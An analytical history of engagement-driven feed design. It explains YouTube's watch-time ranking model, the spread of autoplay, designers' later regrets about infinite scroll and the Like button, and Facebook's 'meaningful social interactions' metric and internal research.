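Lawyers questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) quotes his reply that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and that its purpose is to give people value. He added that a lot of scrolling would be a sign the recommendations weren't working. This is consistent with what he said in 2015, and he may well be right about the intended function. But the goal was measured in hours, so a change that added hours without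 adding value would have counted towards it in full.

### How the ranking model learned to predict watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explained how YouTube's software ranked videos to meet the new target. One neural network reduced millions of videos to a few hundred candidates by predicting what the user would watch next. A second network scored the candidates using hundreds of facts about the user and the video. The most useful facts were about how the user had previously interacted with the same video or similar ones.

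The second network was trained on impressions, the occasions on which YouTube showed a user a video's thumbnail. An ordinary click-prediction model counts every impression equally and learns the odds of a click. YouTube's engineers instead gave an impression without a click a weight of 1, and an impression with a click a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching. They called this weighted logistic regression.

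To see what it does, take the simplest case, in which the model gives one video the same score *p* every time. YouTube shows the video *N* times and users click *k* times, watching for *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on up to *Tₖ* minutes. Training looks for the value of *p* that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −(*T*₁ + … + *Tₖ*) × log *p* − (*N* − *k*) × log(1 − *p*).

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

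*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*T*₁ + … + *Tₖ*) / (*N* − *k*).

The left side is the odds, and the right side is the total minutes watched divided by the number of impressions without a click. If clicks are rare, *N* − *k* is nearly *N*, so the odds are close to the total minutes divided by all impressions, which is the expected watch time from showing the video once. To rank videos for a user, the software takes the exponential of the network's final output, which gives these odds.

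Two videos with 1,000 impressions each show how far this can depart from ranking by clicks.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 20 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 5 |
| Click rate | 10% | 2% |
| Total minutes watched | 50 | 100 |
| Minutes per impression | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Odds the model learns | 50 / 900 = 0.056 | 100 / 980 = 0.102 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first by five to one. Ranking by the odds puts B first by nearly two to one.

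The approximation slightly favours videos with many clicks. Suppose video C also gets 100 clicks, each for 0.95 minutes. Its total is 95 minutes, less than B's 100, but its odds are 95 / 900, or 0.106, so it ranks above B. The error is small when click rates are low, as Covington and his colleagues said they were.

The engineers knew they were predicting a proxy. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) quotes their remark that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" and have to work from noisy behavioural signals. In the example, B wins because people spent more time on it. The model would give the same score to two videos that each held people for five minutes, even if people watched one because it was useful and the other because they kept waiting for something that never came.

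### Where selection acts

An A/B test selects between rival versions. Training a ranking model is not quite selection in that sense, because the software has a single set of parameters and repeatedly calculates which small adjustment would reduce the error. The error measures how far the model's predictions are from what viewers did, so a correct prediction that one viewer will give up after three seconds scores as well in training as a correct prediction that another will stay for an hour.

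The pressure towards longer viewing comes from how the company uses the predictions. The software sorts videos by expected watch time, so videos that hold people's attention get more viewers. Engineers also test trained models against each other on live users and keep the one that produces better figures. Covington and his colleagues wrote that they were constantly tuning the ranking objective based on live A/B tests. Engineers may therefore keep a model because it raises watch time, even if training set its individual parameters to make predictions accurate.

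Interface features such as autoplay usually go through the launch routine within weeks, but creators face a slower process. People whose videos rank well earn money and make more videos, and others imitate them, while people whose videos rank badly may give up. Goodrow remembered a call from a man who had left his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. After YouTube changed what it selected for in March 2012, the man, who hadn't changed his videos, could no longer pay his mortgage and expected to have to go back to work.

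Creators can also try to anticipate the ranking, as YouTube found in 2012. Some made shorter videos, hoping more viewers would finish them, and others made longer ones, hoping to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups they were mistaken, since it was favouring videos that led to longer sessions overall. The selection could work even if nobody understood it, because the ranking would give more viewers to any creators whose videos happened to keep sessions going.

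Companies also compete for users and advertisers over years. The case for calling the process selection is weakest here, because there are only a few large companies and they differ in many ways at once. They can also choose, to some extent, the measure by which outsiders judge them. In 2015 Facebook advertised 4 billion video views a day, counting any video a user saw for at least three seconds, and would not disclose watch time. YouTube, which was strong on watch time, had stopped publishing its number of views.

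A video can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another. The living-room video about the fight did well for its creator while views were the target, but it wasted the time of people who might have gone elsewhere. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages, presumably placed there because its software predicted that people would watch them, and began to demote such material. In a 2021 post by Goodrow, YouTube reported that demoting it increased watch time across the site by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on it.

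This result counts against the idea that selecting for time spent always produces the most lurid feed. It also shows that the length of a trial matters, since a two-week test might have missed the gain. But YouTube still used watch time to present the change as a success, so we can't tell from this example what the company would have done with a change that made people happier but reduced watch time by half a percent.

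### Autoplay comes to Netflix, Facebook and YouTube

YouTube had a limited form of autoplay early on. Its *Latest Changes to Video Page* (2010) announced a switch that controlled whether a playlist moved on to the next video automatically. The company planned to turn it on by default whenever it had a good enough set of videos to play next, and promised users could easily turn it off.

Netflix announced Post-Play, its version of autoplay, for its website and the PlayStation 3 on 15 August 2012 (The Next Web, *Netflix introduces post-play feature to keep you watching TV for hours*, 2012). At the end of an episode, the credits shrank and the next episode started after 15 seconds unless the viewer stopped it. After a film, Netflix offered three suggestions (Advanced Television, *Netflix launches 'Post-play' experience*, 2012). When the feature reached Android phones and tablets in 2014, two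 Netflix managers, one of them a director of engagement management, wrote that Post-Play made it "even easier to watch more" (Mann, *Netflix adds Post-Play to Android*, 2014).

The designers of infinite scroll emphasised a purpose at least somewhat different from the extra time that companies later valued. With Post-Play, the stated purpose and the valued result were nearly the same. Netflix said the feature was for watching more, and it seems to have kept it because people did watch more.

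The evidence about Netflix's autoplay tests is a comment on the forum Hacker News by someone who claimed to have built the feature. Ather reports the comment in *Netflix's 'autoplay' button creator reveals its shocking origin story*, though nobody has confirmed who wrote it. According to the commenter, Netflix tested ideas on 100,000 users at a time and judged them by hours watched and by whether customers stayed. Autoplay increased hours watched by far more than any other feature the team had tested. Some colleagues doubted the figure because Netflix would keep playing after a viewer had left the room, which would have added hours that nobody watched.

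The team also compared countdowns of 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and 10 seconds produced the most viewing. Advanced Television reported a 15-second countdown at launch, so Netflix may have run this comparison later, or the commenter may have misremembered. If the result is right, it is surprising, because viewers who have already decided to watch the next episode should prefer the shortest wait, and undecided viewers have the least chance to stop when the countdown is short. The commenter thought that 5 seconds felt jarring, while 10 gave people time to take in what they had just seen. Perhaps some of those who felt hurried pressed stop. Netflix could keep the countdown that produced the most viewing without knowing why it did.

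Facebook began testing autoplay on 12 September 2013, according to The Next Web's *Facebook testing feature on its mobile apps that auto-plays directly uploaded videos* (2013). Videos from some people and musicians started silently as they came into view in the mobile feed. In December, Facebook's *Testing a New Way to Watch Promoted Videos in News Feed* (2013) described autoplay as "a way to make videos more engaging" and reported that views, likes, shares and comments had increased by more than 10 percent. Based on that result, Facebook began a small test of autoplaying advertisements, starting with one for the film *Divergent*.

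Facebook combined four measures in that figure, and they don't mean the same thing. Views are almost bound to rise when videos start without a click. Liking or commenting still takes a deliberate act, so an increase in those is better evidence that people saw something they wanted to respond to. The Next Web's *Facebook adds more auto-playing videos to the News Feed* (2014) reported that Facebook was adding more autoplaying videos by September 2014, and that the company said video views had grown by over 50 percent between May and July. That growth wasn't measured by comparing randomly chosen groups, and part of it may reflect how many videos were starting by themselves.

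YouTube confirmed in December 2014 that it was testing autoplay for suggested videos on a small percentage of users. A spokesman said the company was always looking for ways to help people "more easily find, watch and share videos", according to ETCentric's *YouTube Autoplay Could Change How We Watch Our Videos* (2014). International Business Times reported that by early 2015 the test covered a quarter of YouTube's desktop audience, or more than 100 million people. Detecting a one percent change takes far fewer people, so the test was also a gradual launch. Later that year, Beck reported in *Autoplay Is Now The Default For YouTube Videos* that YouTube had turned autoplay on by default. YouTube doesn't seem to have published the test results.

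International Business Times linked YouTube's autoplay to competition from Facebook and to YouTube's wish to be more like television. A few months later, Goodrow also compared it to television, telling Business Insider to imagine turning on the TV and always finding the programme you most wanted to watch. A columnist in Mountain Times' *Generation Y* wrote that YouTube's autoplay mimicked Netflix's Post-Play, and both did show a countdown and then play another video. But YouTube's 2010 playlist switch came before Post-Play, so YouTube may have been extending its own idea after seeing it succeed elsewhere.

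*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) later found an effect in the same direction when Netflix users turned autoplay off. As with infinite scroll, comparing viewing with and without the feature can't separate people who were glad to be spared a click from people who would have gone to bed if the next episode hadn't started automatically. The countdown experiment came closer to separating them because it varied how long viewers had to decide, but Netflix judged that experiment by hours watched too.

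### What ranking models aim at now

YouTube has since added other measures to watch time. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In his 2021 post, Goodrow explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. YouTube uses a model trained on these answers to predict how everybody else would have responded. He wrote that YouTube doesn't want viewers to regret their time, and gave the example of staying up late to watch random videos when he could have been learning a language.

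This is closer to measuring valued use than anything YouTube described in 2012, but it relies on the minority of viewers who answer surveys. A viewer can also give a video five stars and still regret having watched it at two in the morning. Becca Lewis, a researcher who studies YouTube, told Bergen and Shaw that devoted fans give high ratings to almost anything from their favourite channels, including extremist channels.

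Other companies have kept refining predictions of behaviour. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (Zheng, Chen and Niu, 2025) describes the method that Tubi tested. Watch time is hard to predict because most suggestions lead to no viewing, while a few lead to an hour or more. The Tweedie distribution suits such data because it allows for many exact zeros and a wide range of positive values. Tubi's model therefore predicts minutes directly, whereas YouTube's 2016 model predicted clicks and weighted them by minutes. According to Shaped, Tubi's model raised revenue by 0.4 percent and watch time by a small amount, while a simpler measure of conversion dipped slightly. Zheng and colleagues assume, as YouTube did in 2012, that people watch for longer because they have found what truly interests them.

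In the code that X published in January 2026, the model also predicts whether the user will block, mute or report a post's author, and these predictions lower the post's score. A user who keeps reading posts they would rather have skipped, without blocking, muting or reporting their authors, still raises the scores of similar posts.

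## Why some inventors disowned the results, 2017 to 2026

From 2017 onwards, several people who had designed parts of the modern feed publicly regretted what had become of their work. Their accounts differed, though journalists tend to quote them together as if they had all confessed to the same thing. Most said they hadn't foreseen the effects, but Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, said he and others had understood what they were doing and done it anyway. Aza Raskin said companies' incentives had overridden what he meant infinite scroll to do.

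Tristan Harris invented none of these features, but his earlier criticism made it easier for their inventors to speak out against them. He had worked on design ethics at Google, and in May 2016 he published the essay "How Technology Hijacks People's Minds". As Griffith (2016) summarised it in *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time?*, Harris claimed that products from Facebook to Gmail and Netflix raise engagement by exploiting people's need for approval, sense of obligation and weakness for rewards like those of a slot machine. Griffith granted that high engagement means a service is doing something right, and that people are free to leave. But she thought it impractical to give up email, or a messaging service that all your friends use.

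### Designers who did not foresee the effects

Justin Rosenstein, who helped build Facebook's Like button, told The Ringer in February 2017 that it had achieved much of what he wanted but also "had a lot of unintended consequences". He named one, clickbait, which spreads when people press Like on things that aren't necessarily a good use of their time and the ranking software then shows those things to others. In Alphr's *The inventor of the Facebook Like*, he also expressed regret about how people used Facebook. When he saw people staring at their phones, he said, it was often because they had taken them out to check Facebook notifications.

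Rosenstein thought that every invention has unplanned consequences, and that designers should keep watching for them and making changes. He didn't conclude that he should never have built the Like button. If he still worked at Facebook, he said, he would explore a button that let people mark what they considered the best way to spend their time. That would have given Facebook some data on which uses people valued.

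Leah Pearlman, who proposed the Like button, gave the most detailed account of her own use. By early 2017 she had installed a browser plug-in that replaced her News Feed with a quotation, and had hired someone to promote her comics on Facebook because she could no longer stand the cycle of checking for likes. In VICE's *The Inventor of the ‘Like’ Button Wants You to Stop Worrying About*, she said she bought advertisements to get attention back after a change in ranking reduced the audience for her comics. This is only one person's account, but it includes something usage figures leave out, that she kept checking and wished she didn't.

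Pearlman is only partly repentant, though newspapers often count her among the inventors who regret their work. When VICE asked whether she felt responsible, she replied, "I feel like I should feel responsible, but I don't." She thought the button had been the right thing to build at the time, and that someone else would have built it anyway.

Loren Brichter's pull-to-refresh gesture was well regarded for years. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2013) called it "the most fundamental of gestures" for anyone with a smartphone. In October 2017 Brichter told the *Guardian* that it was addictive, and that he hadn't been mature enough to think about this when he was working on it. He added that apps can now fetch new material by themselves, so the gesture could be dropped. If its original purpose has largely gone, something else must be keeping it in use, perhaps the appeal of an unpredictable reward,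 habit, or the feeling of being in control.

Chris Wetherell led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. Before that, users passed on a tweet by copying it into a new one and typing "RT" with the author's name. Wetherell told BuzzFeed News in July 2019 that he had hoped the button would amplify voices from underrepresented communities. The question of what people would be sharing came up only two or three times during the work. He recalled thinking, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon," as he watched the first Twitter mob use the button.

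Wetherell became seriously alarmed in 2014, during Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. A study of 316,669 Gamergate tweets sent over three days found that about 69 percent were retweets. Without a comparable figure for ordinary topics, this doesn't show that harassers used the retweet button unusually often. But Wetherell was mainly concerned about speed. He argued that copying and pasting had made people look at what they were sharing, and that the button removed that step. He still opposed removing the button everywhere, because people with money could then pay users with large audiences to spread their messages.

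Wetherell's regret is about abuse and misinformation, not about people spending longer on Twitter than they wanted to. It belongs in the same history because the retweet button, like infinite scroll, removed a small effort that had given people time to think. But his account doesn't show that Twitter made anyone's use compulsive.

If these designers are telling the truth, they did not intend the harm, but that doesn't settle what their employers learned later. For example, a designer might not foresee an effect in 2009, and the company might measure it in 2012 and keep the feature because of it.

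### "And we did it anyway"

Sean Parker made a much stronger claim on 8 November 2017, at an event in Philadelphia about cancer research. According to Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he said the people who built Facebook and the applications that followed it were thinking about how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". He said likes and comments gave people "a little dopamine hit", which led them to post more and so get more likes and comments. He called this exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology. He said the inventors, including himself, Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's Kevin Systrom, "understood this consciously. And we did it anyway."

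If Parker was right, Facebook intended from the start to hold people's attention, and it is wrong to say that its modest purposes got out of hand. Such an admission is usually credible because it makes the speaker look bad, but this one was partly a boast. Parker also called the loop exactly the sort of thing "a hacker like myself" would come up with.

Parker also can't have been describing the product he ran when he spoke of people liking and commenting on photos. He was president in 2004 and 2005, and the designer Soleio Cuervo, who joined in late summer 2005, recalled in Frontline's *Soleio Cuervo* that the Facebook he first saw had no photos, News Feed, commenting or Like button. Parker may have been describing what he learned later, since he stayed close to the company, or what he had come to believe about the industry.

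In the same remarks, Parker said he didn't know whether he had really understood the consequences, because a network of one or two billion people has effects nobody intended. Lee (2017), in *Facebook founding president sounds alarm*, treated this as the main point and reported that Parker "had no idea what he was doing". The two statements are consistent if Parker understood how feedback would bring people back, but not what it would do to them or to society at that scale. He would then have foreseen frequent use, but not necessarily use that people wished they could stop.

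Cuervo, who worked on the Like button, contradicted Parker. When Frontline asked him in September 2018 whether the designers had been trying to addict people, he said, "There was no addiction metric or anything to that extent." He also said no when asked whether engagement amounted to addiction to some degree. People engage with a product they find relevant, he said, and Facebook in those years was worried about surviving competition from Myspace and then Google. He acknowledged that engagement was one of the "health metrics" of the business.

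Cuervo's denial is believable, because a company that doesn't measure compulsive use can't aim for it directly. But such a company also can't notice when a successful test has increased compulsive use, so the denial doesn't rule that out.

Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run user growth at Facebook, took a position between Parker's and the designers'. In a talk at Stanford in November 2017, he said, "I feel tremendous guilt" (quoted in Price, 2018, *Trapped*). He told the students that he and his colleagues had known, deep down, that something bad could happen, but had not foreseen the form it would take. A month later he wrote that he hadn't meant to single out Facebook, and that he believed it was a force for good.

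Palihapitiya's vague suspicion is hard to classify as either foresight or ignorance. But growth was his job, so his unease is at least evidence about the people who chose and pursued the metrics, whereas Brichter and Raskin could speak only for themselves.

### "Incentives eat intentions"

Raskin's account of what went wrong has changed in emphasis. In July 2018 he told the BBC programme *Panorama* that platforms were using "behavioural cocaine", and that behind every phone screen were about a thousand engineers trying to make the product as addictive as possible. In a June 2019 tweet, reproduced in Opal's *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX design*, he drew the lesson that making something easy to use doesn't make it best for the user or for humanity.

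By 2026 he mainly blamed incentives. That April he told NPR he had been blind to the fact that "in technology, incentives eat intentions". He argued that any change that lowers engagement also lowers the company's share price and employees' bonuses and lets competitors get ahead. Harris had moved in a similar direction, as the title of 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020) indicates. Rosenstein had too. After appearing in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, he discussed "the human price of today's economic system" on the podcast Talk Easy.

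Raskin's explanation is a claim about selection, so knowing what the inventors wanted can't settle whether it is correct. It could be true even if every designer at every company meant well, because companies would drop a feature that lowered engagement in tests, whatever its designer had hoped. It could also be true if Parker was right that some people meant to capture attention from the start.

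Raskin's claim also needs qualifying, because companies sometimes accept less engagement for a time, as Facebook did with its 2014 rule against clickbait. The incentive he describes may work over a longer period than a single test.

### Raskin's testimony in New Mexico

Raskin testified in Santa Fe on 26 February 2026 in New Mexico's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young people. The jury later found against Meta. Swift (2026) reports in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey to its power* that Raskin told jurors he couldn't stop using infinite scroll even though he understood the psychology behind it. He later told NPR he had testified that infinite scroll removes a cue to stop, and that he used to disappear to the bathroom in the middle of dinner to scroll. He eventually wrote software to break the habit.

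Swift noticed that Raskin generally avoided the word "addiction" in court. Raskin spoke of "my own addiction" on the radio six weeks later. He may have been more careful in front of a jury because the word sounds like a diagnosis, and social media companies argue that no such diagnosis exists.

The following week, the jury watched recorded testimony from Mark Zuckerberg. *Zuckerberg Denies 'Addiction' In Testimony Played To NM Jury* (Salvatore, 2026) reported that he acknowledged "problematic use" was a well-known problem among account holders, but rejected both "addiction" and "habit-forming". Raskin and Zuckerberg therefore agreed that some people have trouble with their use, but disagreed about the cause of that trouble and what to call it.

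Raskin was a good witness to how infinite scroll works and to his own difficulty in stopping. He was less able to say why Meta kept it, because he had never worked there. He told NPR that everyone at the companies "from executives down knew exactly what they were doing", but he based this on internal memos and emails, which readers can judge for themselves.

In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, Aza Raskin recalled that when he designed infinite scroll in 2006, he believed he had failed as a designer whenever he asked users to make a choice they didn't care about. He now recommends restoring the effort he removed, and told NPR that platforms should make people click to reach the next page.

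### Whose intention counts

Twitter and Facebook had different reasons for wanting the retweet. Twitter built it to simplify something its users were already doing. Facebook's leaders, according to BuzzFeed News, were looking for ways to increase engagement and had watched Twitter attract journalists and politicians. In November 2012, eight days after the American election, Facebook introduced its own version, a share button for phones. Wetherell's hopes for underrepresented voices and Facebook's motives are not evidence of each other.

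The same separation can happen inside one company. Rosenstein wanted the Like button to encourage kindness, but Facebook launched it after finding that it increased comments. Cuervo told Frontline that the team had tested it in a few self-contained networks and compared them with the rest of Facebook. If the button had reduced comments, Facebook might well have dropped it, even though it would have been just as good a way to be kind.

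Pearlman similarly told VICE that what used to be 50 comments became 150 likes almost immediately, and that people who got the likes began to post more. She found this satisfying because the figures were what she had expected. Facebook now had a reason to keep the button apart from her wish for tidier comments and Rosenstein's wish for a kinder site.

Different people can therefore intend a feature to do different things at different times. If a manager learns that a feature lengthens visits and keeps it for that reason, the company then intends longer visits, even if the inventor never thought of them. The inventor's sincere surprise ten years later is not evidence that the company lacked that intention.

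Infinite scroll is the clearest case because Raskin didn't work at the companies that popularized it. Whatever he told Twitter and Google about efficiency, they had their own products, metrics and advertisers to consider when deciding whether to use it.

### How much time does scrolling waste?

Accounts of Raskin's regret often repeat the estimate that infinite scrolling wastes more than 200,000 human lifetimes a day. The designer Joe Macleod credits the figure to Raskin, as does Johann Hari in his book *Stolen Focus* (2022).

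The figure of 200,000 lifetimes a day can't be right. A lifetime of 80 years is about 701,000 hours, so 200,000 lifetimes come to about 140 billion hours. That is about 17 hours a day for each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, including babies and people without an internet connection, or 28 hours a day for each of some five billion social media users. It is also 140 times the billion hours that people were watching on YouTube each day in late 2016.

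Raskin himself gives a much smaller number in the Masters of Scale interview, though he says he doesn't remember it exactly: "something like half a million human lifetimes are wasted every month scrolling". His lawsuit testimony seems to have included a version of this estimate, judging by the headline of Salvatore (2026), *'Lifetimes Wasted' From Scrolling Tech, Meta's NM Jury Hears*.

| | 200,000 lifetimes a day | 500,000 lifetimes a month |
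|---|---|---|
| Total hours per day | 140 billion | 11.5 billion |
| Per person alive | 17 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Per social media user | 28 hours | 2.3 hours |

The monthly figure is about twelve times smaller, and it is possible. The daily figure may have come from confusing a day with a month, since 200,000 lifetimes a month would be about 34 minutes a day for each person alive, but this is a guess.

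Even the monthly figure is too high as an estimate of wasted time. Users usually average a little over two hours a day on social media in industry surveys, so half a million lifetimes a month is roughly all the time people spend on it. To call all of that time wasted, Raskin would have to include time spent on messages from family, repair videos and everything else people were glad to have seen.

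The total also includes time people would have spent scrolling even if they had to click for each new page. If infinite scroll increased time on social media by 10 percent, it would account for about 45,000 of the 500,000 lifetimes, and users would regret only part of that time. That would still be an enormous amount, but a good estimate requires knowing how much use infinite scroll adds and how much of that added use is compulsive.

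### Pride, blame and memory

In 2012, Hugh Williams told the story of Microsoft's infinite scroll without expressing regret. He was pleased that Facebook, Twitter and others had taken a similar approach, and he offered the invention as an example of how good ideas come from studying data. One reader thanked him and hoped he had made a lot of money, while another called infinite scroll a stupid idea because it made older posts hard to find. Williams wrote his post five years before the best-known disavowals, so it doesn't show what he thinks now. He also had less to regret, because his image search served people who were looking for something in particular.

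Some critics think the regretful inventors exaggerate what their products do. In *The myth of social-media addiction*, Dinsmore (2018) responded to the *Panorama* programme by saying it was hardly surprising that a company would do all it could to keep people online longer, but she questioned whether this made the products addictive. She is right to separate the two, since a company can try hard to capture attention and fail, or succeed mainly by offering things people like.

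Others object to the idea that one person could be responsible. Martin Reeves, who co-wrote a history of the Like button, argued against the "lone genius" view of it in Daily Creative's *Chasing Likes* (2025). Infinite scroll also had more than one origin. If Raskin had never thought of it, other companies could have copied it from Microsoft, though his advice to Twitter and Google may have sped up its adoption. In court he called himself "an inventor" of infinite scroll, which is more accurate than headlines calling him the inventor.

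That objection reduces the blame any one designer deserves, but it doesn't make the effects smaller. It moves attention to the people who decided to adopt and keep these features. Guarna (2026), in *A Media History of the Infinite Feed*, likewise traces the feed to particular decisions and the people who made them.

Several of the speakers also had something to gain. Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for less harmful design, and his warnings get more attention because he helped invent what he warns about. In the interview where Rosenstein regretted that people stare at notifications, he also promoted Asana, his company's work-management software, as a tool that encourages accountability. Parker had left Facebook long before he criticised it. None of this shows that they were insincere, and people who defend the products also have careers and reputations to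 protect. But it is a reason to give more weight to their first-hand accounts than to their theories about the industry.

Memory is a further difficulty, because most of these statements came at least eight years after the events. Within a few months, Pearlman gave two different reasons for wanting the Like button. In *Do You Like Me?* (2016), she recalled colleagues telling her in the hallway that they had liked something she shared, and wondering how much more validation she might be missing. In 2017 she told The Ringer that she had wanted to reduce clutter. She could easily have had both motives, but under the first the button was meant to supply the approval that people later found hard to stop seeking, while under the second it did so by accident.

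In 2006, Atul Varma commented that a page break gives readers a chance to leave. That comment is better evidence of what people at Humanized understood at the time than anyone's recollection twenty years later.

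## Facebook's change of target and its internal research, 2018 to 2021

The history of Facebook's News Feed after 2017 depends less on people's memories, because employees wrote a great deal down while they were changing it. Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began a series on them called the Facebook Files in September 2021. Her lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies, which 17 news organisations obtained and which became known as the Facebook Papers.

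Haugen chose which documents to take, and the employ
memos among them are not company decisions. Writing for Facebook in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations". But the collection also includes test results and the conditions executives set for launching a change, and outsiders had seen very little of either before.

### From time spent to "meaningful social interactions"

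In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He said research had shown that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the remaining time would be more valuable.

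Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, described the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The software would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends, such as a request for advice or a much-debated news article, and rank them higher. Businesses and publishers would lose space. Facebook called the new target metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

Facebook was replacing time spent with measures such as comments, which it hoped were closer to use that people valued. Axios described this at the time as a move from time spent to engagement, but time spent is also a measure of engagement.

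Facebook also had a business reason for the change, which it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal memos that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Concern for users and for the business both favoured the change, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

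### How Facebook counted a meaningful interaction

Facebook had a little over a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 on how the company chose them. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

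The points therefore reflected both what users called meaningful and what would get them to post again, and these can differ. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. People who say in a survey that they value comments in general may not value insulting ones.

In the early 2018 version, a like earned 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment usually counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. Metz reports that saying you would attend an event earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook could then adjust the total for closeness, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

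Suppose one user posts a photo of a new baby and another posts an article that starts an argument. In this example, a short comment earns 15 points, the value that *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports for a one-word comment before late 2020.

| | Points each | Baby photo | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 likes = 120 | 10 likes = 10 |
| Love or angry reactions | 5 | 20 love = 100 | 30 angry = 150 |
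| Short comments | 15 | 8 comments = 120 | none |
| Long comments | 30 | 2 comments = 60 | 40 comments = 1,200 |
| Total interactions | | 150 | 80 |
| Total points | | 400 | 1,360 |

The argument scores more than three times as many points from about half as many interactions. Its 40 long comments might come from eight people who keep answering each other. Even if everyone in the argument is a stranger to everyone else, and everyone who responds to the photo is a friend with a multiplier of 1, the argument still scores higher, by 408 points to 400.

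In practice, the software had to rank posts before most of the comments existed, so it relied on the predicted chance of each response.

### What happened to time spent

In an earnings release quoted by Nieman Lab, Facebook announced on 31 January 2018 that it had made changes that reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) puts the fall at about 5 percent, which implies a previous total of around a billion hours a day. Zuckerberg gave the 50 million figure only twenty days after Mosseri had said that the new ranking would arrive "over the next few months", so the figure can hardly measure the effect of MSI and must mostly reflect changes that Facebook had already made.

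Accounts disagree about how MSI affected the time people spent on Facebook. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had declined as predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed, revenue and daily users among the figures that MSI increased during 2018. Both accounts could be right if people spent longer in the feed but less time elsewhere on Facebook, for instance watching video, or if the tests covered different months.

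The same note records that in April 2018 staff found MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook's Android app each day. According to the note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer effective for "growing sessions" (visits to the app) and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

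Zuckerberg had said people should watch less video. The reason given in the note for bringing video back was daily users, not well-being. Facebook may still have had good reasons to treat countries differently, since people in some places use it mainly for news or entertainment.

### Rewards for divisive posts

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that MSI was rewarding divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed was struggling to find an audience for its stories about animals and self-care.

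Peretti had an interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own staff found something similar. That November, a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and then found the same pattern among 13 other popular publishers and sites. This was only a correlation, so negative comments might attract clicks, or upsetting stories might attract both. Either way, publishers who wanted traffic had a reason to upset people, and the researcher warned that some would do so.

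Political parties told Facebook that the change in ranking had led them to post more negative content. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative as a result. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "you use what works".

Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, and outside measurements are hard to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes could account for much of that. Nieman Lab cites a 2019 report that found more articles about abortion, religion and guns doing well after the change. Facebook's data scientists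 had the company's own data, so their evidence is stronger. They concluded that giving so much weight to reshared material made angry voices louder, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

MSI also had some of the effects Facebook wanted. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and close friends' posts were more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys by Facebook in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

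### Which fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later examined a part of the ranking called downstream MSI, which credited a post for the comments and shares it was likely to get as people passed it along. A post could therefore rank highly in a user's feed because of how strangers might react to it later.

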